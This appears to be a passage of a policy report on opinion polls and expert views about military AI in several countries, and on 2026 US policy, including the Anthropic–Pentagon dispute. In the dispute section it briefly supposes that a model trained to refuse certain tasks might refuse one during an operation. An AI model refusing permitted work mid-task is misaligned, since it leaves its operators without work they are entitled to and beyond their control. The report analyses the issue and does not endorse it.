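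The agreement disappears when pollsters ask what the military may do. The table compares answers to three questions from the youngest and oldest groups that each pollster reported.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Women | Men | Youngest | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% | 36% | 50% | 26% | 56% |
| Support the military using AI to select targets (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 20% | 56% | 29% | 42% | 24% | 47% |
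| More concerned than excited about AI (AI Policy Institute) | 61% | 52% | 65% | 47% | 41% | 73% |

Party differences are even larger when a question names a politician. In the Change Research poll, 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 4% with Hegseth, while 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic and 62% with Hegseth. Change Research writes that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but most Republicans in its poll sided with Hegseth.

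The parties may also be moving apart on the speed of AI development. In an Economist/YouGov poll (2026) from late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll that Fortune reports, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. Trump's opposition to a slowdown could explain the drop among Republicans, but different pollsters often get different results, and two polls aren't enough to establish a trend.

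Older Americans tend to be more worried about AI than younger Americans, but also more willing to use it in war. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But older people were more than twice as likely as the youngest adults to consider American leadership very important, and about twice as likely to support AI that selects targets. This may be because they are more afraid of other countries' AI or trust the US military more.

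The evidence is mixed on whether young people worry less about AI in general. They were the least concerned group in the AI Policy Institute's survey, but in October people under 30 expressed more concern than those aged 60 and over. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were also more likely than those aged 65 and over to prefer a careful approach. Young people oppose military uses of AI much more consistently. In a Quinnipiac University poll, Generation Z, born from 1997 to 2008, opposed using AI to select targets by 69% to 24%.

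Women are more cautious than men on almost every question for which pollsters published separate figures for each. They worry more about AI, care less about American leadership and are less supportive of AI in weapons. In the Change Research poll, 48% of women and 36% of men said that AI companies should be able to refuse military uses of their technology.

Republicans support military AI more than Democrats do, but they don't all want an arms race. In ITIF's poll, 35% of Republicans favored developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 44% preferred research without deployment. On another question, 48% said the United States must develop these weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, and 34% said the weapons are so dangerous and unethical that they should be banned.

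## Public and expert opinion in China, Europe and other countries

Like Americans, people in other countries accept most military uses of AI but are uneasy about machines that kill on their own. Their survey answers measure what they would accept more than what they expect to happen. Chinese defense scholars have written more directly about how military AI could lead to war, though they work under censorship.

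### Support for six uses of military AI

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries for Jungherr and colleagues between late January and early March 2026. People rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses involve killing and three don't. Within each group, the AI's role grows from analyzing information, to recommending what to do, to acting by itself.

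| Country | Find supply routes in satellite images | Recommend evacuation routes | Jam enemy communications with drones | Find targets for air strikes | Suggest attacks during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
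| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

The midpoint of this scale is 4, and the only average rating below it was the United Kingdom's for autonomous killing, which was the least popular use in every country. Autonomy seems to bother people mainly when it is lethal. Germans rated a system that destroys enemy units by itself 0.65 points lower than one that suggests attacks, but they rated drones that jam communications only 0.19 points lower than software that recommends evacuation routes.

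The question described the autonomous weapon as a "defense system". People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle rated it lower, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that this link would have been stronger for an offensive weapon. People were much stricter when asked a general question. In every country they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and average agreement ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Many of them must have accepted this principle and still found the defensive weapon fairly appropriate.

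Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The best predictor was whether someone thought AI benefits society in general. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support. Chinese respondents rated AI's benefits to society 0.87 points higher than British respondents did, which would account for about half of the 0.78-point gap in their support for military AI. More hawkish people were also more supportive, but hawkishness was a weaker predictor.

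Living next to a threatening neighbor doesn't reliably increase support. Taiwan was the second most supportive of the nine and Finland the second least. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were slightly more supportive, with three points less trust going with about 0.15 points more support. Distrust of China made no clear difference anywhere, even in Taiwan.

This is some evidence against the idea that people support military AI because they fear a particular rival. But the survey covered only whether each power behaves responsibly in the world, not whether it is building AI weapons. In Gallup's American poll, support for autonomous weapons rose sharply when the question specified that other countries had built them first.

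The survey left out several countries that matter a great deal for military AI, including Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also left out Russia and Ukraine, which are using autonomous drones against each other.

### Why people who fear AI may still want it in the army

People who consider AI risky were slightly more supportive of military AI in a study by Jungherr and colleagues, who had expected them to be less supportive. Among people in the same country with similar views on AI's benefits and the other topics in the model, each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support.

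The unexpected result concerns individuals within a country, and comparing countries gives a different impression. China had the lowest average perceived risk and the highest support, while the United Kingdom had nearly the highest perceived risk and the lowest support.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity. A person who believes that AI is dangerous, and that other countries will use it anyway, may conclude that their own army needs it. This is the same security dilemma that North's generals face, applied to voters. If this explanation is right, warnings about AI could increase support for an arms race.

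The risk questions fit this explanation poorly because none of them mentioned war or a foreign country. Respondents judged whether AI would cause unemployment, take away people's control over their lives, help political parties manipulate voters, and threaten humanity's existence, so a high risk score could mostly reflect worry about jobs.

The researchers also suggest that both answers reflect how important a person thinks AI is. Someone who expects AI to change everything may see both large dangers and large military uses. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often feel both.

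Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to almost any statement. In Taiwan, respondents agreed on average that military force is never justified (5.48) and that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31). Such people would give high ratings to both AI risk and support for military AI without connecting the two. This habit could also explain another unexpected finding, that people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, again by 0.10 points for each point of confidence.

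The survey can't separate these explanations, because all respondents answered the same questions, and only once. In an experiment, researchers could tell a random half of the respondents that a rival is building military AI. If strategic necessity explains the support, this news should increase it most among people who think AI is dangerous.

The survey item closest to the subject of catastrophe was the risk statement "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity." It does not mention armies or a race. Average agreement ranged from 4.85 in Italy to 5.65 in France, with China at 4.89 and the United States at 5.59. These scores are fairly high, but people can agree that unchecked AI "could" pose such a threat without thinking it likely. The German version used a word meaning "will", which may be why Germany's average was only 5.03.

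### National or international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. Unlike rating one idea at a time, this makes people decide what matters most to them.

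Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in their aim (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), who wrote them (governments or technology companies) and where they applied (nationally or internationally).

Suppose someone prefers an international safety rule written by governments to a national innovation rule written by companies. That single choice doesn't show which feature the person cared about. But over thousands of choices, international proposals are as likely as national ones to be about safety or to come from governments. If people choose the international proposals more often, it must be because they are international.

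Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%. International rules had an overall advantage of only about three percentage points, but it was larger for warfare than for the workplace or policing. Lundgren and Tallberg think this is because the effects of military AI obviously cross borders.

People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. In the two countries that matter most to an AI arms race, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. These country results combine all three subjects, so they don't show whether Chinese and American respondents feel differently about weapons than about workplaces. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but so slightly that the result could be due to chance.

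People who prefer international rules may not be willing to give up weapons. The proposals left out what a country would lose, who would check that others obeyed, and whether a rival would sign. Some people may have chosen international rules to restrain other countries.

Support for international rules may also depend on who writes them. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, based on surveys in 25 countries, found that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. Rules that the United States and China wrote together might therefore be less popular than the hypothetical ones in the experiment.

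### Where AI ranks among people's worries

The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). AI ranked behind inflation, war and climate change but ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries.

It is hard to say how much of this worry is about military competition, because someone who fears an AI-driven war between the United States and China could have chosen AI, war or geopolitical rivalries. The most common fears included losing jobs, losing control of advanced AI and misuse by bad actors, and many people described AI that "takes control".

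AI also looks more prominent in a survey about the next five years than in one about the present. When Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most pressing problem for *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), the leading answers concerned the economy, work, governance and safety. A third of people can be seriously worried about AI in the future without it being the main problem in their lives today.

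People in richer countries were generally more pessimistic in the Public First survey. Views of AI's effect on society were most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, and people in Vietnam, India and Brazil were also optimistic. People in China would probably have been among the more optimistic too, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists China among the countries with the most favorable opinions of AI.

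### What Chinese defense scholars fear

Chinese officials call the military's adoption of AI "intelligentization". Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that the PLA considers it essential to matching or exceeding American military power by mid-century. A common Chinese phrase for this ambition is "overtaking on the curve", which refers to passing a faster car on a bend.

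Most of the Chinese scholars cited in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, thought the new technologies could encourage preemptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defense industry wrote 16.

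Many of their fears are about unreliable software. Some scholars warned that people could lose control of AI systems or trust them too much, and that either could lead to escalation. Others thought AI whose reasoning nobody can explain would be risky in nuclear command or early warning systems. Geist and Lohn have very similar worries, as do the American practitioners in IST's survey.

Chinese scholars also described problems particular to the PLA. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Data from exercises may not help much, because exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles. Researchers at a naval academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. With these problems, the PLA could field a system that works well in exercises but fails in combat.

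Even so, the scholars Bresnick studied seemed to favor building military AI. Most believed the United States was ahead, and they saw AI as China's best chance of winning a future war. This combination of views is what one would expect in a security dilemma.

The articles can't show how common these fears are among Chinese experts, because Bresnick selected the 59 for discussing obstacles. They also all appeared before 2023, and Chinese companies had not yet released the models the PLA now wants to use.

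More recent Chinese writing focuses on nuclear weapons. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, describes Chinese concern that American AI could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea. The United States might then destroy them with precise long-range weapons, and better missile defenses could stop missiles fired from any launchers that survived. Yuan cites a 2025 article by two Chinese scholars, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, on how American military AI affects stability between the two countries.

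Yuan also attributes to Beijing the view that American military AI would drive an arms race and increase the risk of nuclear use. This is close to the claim that military AI competition could lead to catastrophe, but its footnote contains only the placeholder "Chinese sources here". The view also blames only the United States, while Yuan separately quotes a study's claim that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space and hopes eventually to track American submarines around the world, which would give American planners the same fear.

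Another CSET review found that many Chinese experts worried about AI developments in China as well as in the United States. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Chinese military theorists are less confident about controlling escalation in a nuclear crisis than in a conventional one. The analysis suggests that AI may be weakening their belief that China can control a crisis at all, which could give the two countries a topic for talks.

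Some Chinese experts also see opportunities to use AI in nuclear command and control as the models improve, according to the Jamestown Foundation. AI could process the warnings while a person still made the final decision. American practitioners were similarly more willing to trust AI in protective roles than in command.

China's leaders might also automate their military for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, an American analysis, suggests that if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership could turn to AI-assisted command to guard against disloyalty. An agreement that eased competition with the United States wouldn't remove that motive.

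### What Chinese AI scientists have said

Civilian AI scientists in China have been more concerned with losing control of AI than with battlefield accidents. In 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI.

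This shows that some of China's most prominent computer scientists take the danger seriously enough to warn about it publicly alongside Western colleagues. But they didn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how much a race between states would add to the risk. Like the signers of open letters, they can't speak for their whole field. The heads of several leading Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, which suggests others in the field are more willing to take the risk.

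### Experts in India and elsewhere

Many Indian experts see China as the main rival to worry about. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes the Chinese military's adoption of AI as India's primary security challenge and argues that Indian policymakers need to understand what that military is training with. A Chinese system built to counter the US Navy can also alarm India, so competition between two countries can unintentionally draw in a third.

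Indian specialists also worry about accidents. In a policy brief in APLN's collection *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, Manpreet Sethi examines how military AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and make inadvertent escalation more likely. Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat review the escalation risks of putting AI into nuclear systems. In the same collection, Suon Choi argues that AI could strengthen South Korea's deterrence but is also transforming the strategic situation on the Korean Peninsula.

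European experts have raised similar concerns for years. Two German experts, Altmann and Sauer, compared a battle between drone swarms to a stock market flash crash. Their argument applies to any two armies with fast autonomous weapons.

Benjamin Ho of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) told a workshop in Singapore that the United States and China both had limited political will to deal with the risks of AI. According to RSIS's *AI and Regional Security Workshop* (2026), he contrasted American concern about China's military rise with Chinese fears about what AI could do to society. If he is right, the two governments could agree that AI is dangerous but worry about different dangers.

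### How far to trust answers from China

Chinese survey results could be misleading because respondents are afraid to criticize the government or because they use rating scales differently from people in other countries, and these two problems need different remedies.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than other respondents did, even proposals with opposite aims, which they attribute to how people use the rating scale. This may also partly explain China's high support for military AI in the nine-country survey. Jungherr and colleagues treat their comparisons of country averages as approximate.

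Comparing answers within China avoids much of this problem, because if Chinese respondents add half a point to everything, the difference between two of their answers stays the same. Chinese respondents rated autonomous killing 0.42 points below AI that suggests attacks. The gap was 0.52 points in the United States and 0.22 in Taiwan. The evidence that Chinese people are wary of autonomous killing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they support military AI more than Americans do.

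Making people choose between proposals also removes differences in how they use a scale, but it doesn't remove fear, and a Chinese respondent might choose national rules because they seem like the loyal answer. Chinese respondents rated their own country 6.17 out of 7 on average for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans rated theirs 4.64. Sincere patriotism and caution may both contribute to the difference.

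Only 6.6% of Chinese respondents said they couldn't assess any of the six military uses, compared with 28.5% in France. This is weak evidence that they weren't afraid of questions about the military. Fear might lead people to avoid such questions, but a nervous person may also find it safer to give an approving answer than to give none.

A list experiment could help, because respondents never have to say which statements they agree with. Researchers would show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half would see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China's army is adopting AI too quickly." If the averages were 2.1 and 2.6, about half of the second group would have to agree with the sensitive statement. Neither survey included such a test.

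Some survey questions also make less sense in China. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether AI would help political parties communicate with voters or manipulate them, and used the answers in their measures of AI's benefits and risks. China is ruled by one party, so it is unclear how respondents there understood these questions.

Expert writing has different weaknesses. Bresnick warns that scholars may censor themselves and that the state can remove whole publications. Because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, he treated recommendations for improvement as signs of a weakness in the PLA. This approach is sensible but could mislead, since an author may recommend better sensors without thinking the current ones are bad.

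Chinese authors may also exaggerate problems for ordinary reasons, such as seeking funding. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well behind the best foreign ones and called for government funding for companies like those he represents. American defense companies have the same incentive.

Censorship should make Chinese scholars' criticism of their own military's AI more believable than their criticism of America's. A scholar risks little by writing that American AI threatens China's nuclear weapons, so that claim may reflect the official line as much as personal judgment. Writing that the PLA's own AI might misfire and start a war is riskier. The scholars who did so mostly wrote in Chinese for other specialists, so they probably weren't trying to reassure Americans.

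## How these views shape US military and AI policy

Beliefs about AI can shape policy when officials hold them, when experts or companies press them on officials, or when voters reward politicians who share them. In 2026, American military policy mostly followed the view, already held by the officials in charge, that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect AI. Members of Congress tried to add limits and got furthest on nuclear launch decisions, where hardly anyone disagrees.

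### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a January 9 memorandum. "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). He told commanders to treat how fast they adopt AI as a decisive measure and to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

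Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what the people responsible for it want. Hegseth was comparing two risks, and he did not deny that military AI could go wrong. Which risk is larger depends on what the AI is used for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of testing reduces an army's military advantage by 2 units and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2%. The extra month is worthwhile if a failure would do more than about 67 units of harm (2 divided by 0.03). If the software orders spare parts and a failure would do 10 units of harm, the army should skip the extra month, and Hegseth's rule is sensible. The rule is reckless for an air defense system that could start a war by mistake, because the harm could be in the thousands and the army should wait.

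Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon will judge success by how fast it adopts AI rather than how well the AI works. Officers who are judged by how many systems they deploy have little reason to report that one isn't ready.

Hegseth wrote that the US military "must build on its lead over our adversaries", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In Armstrong's model, a team that is ahead can give up some of its lead to be safer, but Hegseth wanted to extend the lead. If policymakers see a reason to hurry whether the United States is ahead or behind, better evidence about China's progress won't persuade them to slow down.

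The same belief in speed is now reshaping the armed forces. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the military (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team setting it up plans to have it partly working by October 1, 2027. A new command of this kind needs approval from Congress, but the team's leaders wrote in a November memo that without legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

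Hegseth argued for the command mainly on cost. He named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, and he compared the longbow to cheap drones that can destroy expensive weapons. An army could find this argument persuasive even if it had no rival in AI, so the command is weaker evidence of an arms race than the January strategy.

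### Trump's June memorandum

On June 5, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the military 120 days to change its buying rules so it can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies.

Trump justified the hurry by writing that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept fielding military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum's aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and it doesn't name China.

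In this argument, a rival's carelessness is a reason for the United States to speed up. It could equally be a reason to fear an accident that harms both countries, which faster AI adoption wouldn't prevent. The argument also depends on the assumption that the rival would keep going if the United States slowed down. Trump used similar reasoning about AI in general. Fortune reported in October that he opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain from it. His administration's looser rules on selling chips to China are hard to reconcile with that fear.

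Chinese officials can also read the memorandum. South's generals in the earlier example worried because they couldn't inspect North's software, but here a president has openly said that he wants a decisive advantage over every adversary. A cautious Chinese planner would probably believe him, even if he wrote the memorandum mainly for Americans.

The memorandum is less dismissive of safety than the January strategy. Trump told agencies to make sure their AI is reliable and controllable, and he defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. He also ordered common testing methods and a test range for military and intelligence AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the document in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails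 on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Trump also canceled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its attached guidance, which had forbidden agencies to take people out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's public text doesn't list forbidden uses or mention nuclear weapons, although he ordered a classified annex and a further policy on how agencies govern AI. The Pentagon can still keep people in charge of launches under its other policies. But a president can cancel those policies with a signature, which is one reason some members of Congress want a law requiring human control.

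### The rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense, weapons must allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must work under realistic conditions.

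The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban weapons that kill without a person's approval, though people often think it does. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon has added to the confusion by describing the directive, in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The human judgment the directive calls for doesn't have to mean a person in the loop for each attack. A commander could use judgment in deciding where and when to release a drone and then let it choose its own target.

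The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some senior defense leaders have said the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. About one in seven Americans took the same position in Gallup's poll.

The Pentagon had until September 3 to rewrite its 2023 rules on autonomous weapons. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, so the 2023 rules presumably still apply. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war.

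Some of the resistance comes from people who want American weapons to work. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could endanger American troops and allies, especially if it shortened testing or weakened commanders' control. He asked how the new rules would stop AI weapons from attacking American troops, and whether an enemy could deliberately cause an accident so that allies would close their bases to US forces (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). Gallego is making Jackson's argument that managing risk is part of competing. That argument can persuade officials who don't expect a catastrophe, but it covers only the dangers that would hurt the United States in ordinary operations.

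### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

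In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. These dates come from a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Between February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

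The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might cut off its software because of "ideological" views about AI safety, Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon had no plans to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic had forbidden, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mostly about who sets the limits. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government. Thayer (2026) sided with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier may decline the government's business but may not keep control over lawful military operations.

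Anthropic replied that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argued that it can't control its models once the military installs them in classified systems. If that is true, the company couldn't shut Claude down during an operation, although a model trained to refuse certain tasks might still refuse one at a critical moment. Anthropic accused the government of punishing it for its views.

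Anthropic and two appeals court judges have both based arguments on AI's unpredictability. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon drop Claude, while Anthropic gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The judges' reasoning would also apply to models from the companies that replace Anthropic.

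Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of the designations. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary, as SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reported. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering with how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

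The final rulings also went in opposite directions. In August, Lin struck down the designation in her case, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim." On September 25, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI shutting down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

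That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) called a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

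### What a company can and can't change

Anthropic tried to turn a belief about risk into policy by writing it into a contract, and so far this has mostly backfired. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that many people see the rule on contracts as a response to Anthropic.

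The company was also in a weak position because its rivals, according to Axios, accepted the "all lawful use" standard. If several companies sell similar models, one company's refusal affects who gets the contract more than what the military can do. A refusal by all of them would matter far more, but each has reason to accept the terms if it expects the others to. People make the same argument against a country slowing down alone.

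Anthropic's stand deprived the Pentagon of access to a leading model and drew attention to a question that few Americans had been following, but it has not changed the Pentagon's policy.

Experts may have more influence when they take government jobs. Horowitz was a political scientist before he helped revise the 2023 directive, and the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" later appeared in the Senate's proposed law. Lawmakers can copy wording from a Pentagon policy far more easily than they can turn a survey or an open letter into law.

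### Congress and nuclear launch decisions

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill on June 10, five days after Trump signed his memorandum. The draft would bar the military from using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee drew on several bills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

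| Sponsors | What they proposed | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|
| Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck, 2023 | Ban AI from nuclear launch decisions | Included such a ban |
| Gillibrand, June 2, 2026 | Ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons | Left it out |
| Coons and Reed, June 8, 2026 | A set of rules for autonomous weapons and military AI | Adopted most of it |
| Kelly and Subramanyam, 2026 | A separate bill on the same subject | Used substantial parts of it |

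Senators Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff introduced their own bills. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

Without Gillibrand's ban, software could still help choose targets for nuclear weapons. The launch ban would write into law the red line that nearly all the practitioners in IST's survey chose. Like that red line, it would not stop a president from acting on a false warning.

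The committee tried to explain what human judgment over autonomous weapons requires. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the military must keep records of how it selects targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. If units report honestly, this is one of the draft's more useful provisions, because the data could reveal faults before a crisis occurs.

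Other parts look weaker. The committee wants commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, but an officer can be responsible for an attack that happened too fast to stop. The committee would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

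The committee supported military AI while seeking limits on it. It largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems more than three months before Hegseth announced one. The Republican majority accepted text based mainly on a Democratic bill, perhaps because its limits would still let the Pentagon adopt AI quickly.

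None of this committee draft has legal force unless both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it.

### Whether public opinion caused any of this

The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "permissive consensus" in 1961 for situations where most citizens accept the general direction of a policy and leave the details to their leaders. Scholars later used it to explain how European governments could build common institutions for years while voters took little notice. In such cases the public sets only the outer limits of policy, and leaders who stay within them rarely suffer politically.

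Most Americans want people to control lethal force, but few were following the Anthropic dispute closely in February, and few voters ranked AI among their top issues in late spring. Anthropic, the Pentagon and the Senate committee all say they support human control but mean different things by it, so a voter who isn't following closely can't easily tell which of them is offering the least human control.

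"Consensus" may be too strong a word, though. In March, more Americans opposed than supported using AI to select military targets, yet the military kept expanding its use of Maven, which helps commanders select them. Officials seem to have been able to act because few people were paying attention, not because most agreed.

Almost everyone wants people to make nuclear launch decisions, so the Senate's ban would look the same whether lawmakers were following voters, experts or existing policy. IST's survey of practitioners can't have caused the ban, because it closed on July 15, five weeks after the committee finished its draft. The ban's sponsors had also proposed it in 2023, before any of the 2026 polls. Lawmakers and practitioners probably both drew on the same older consensus.

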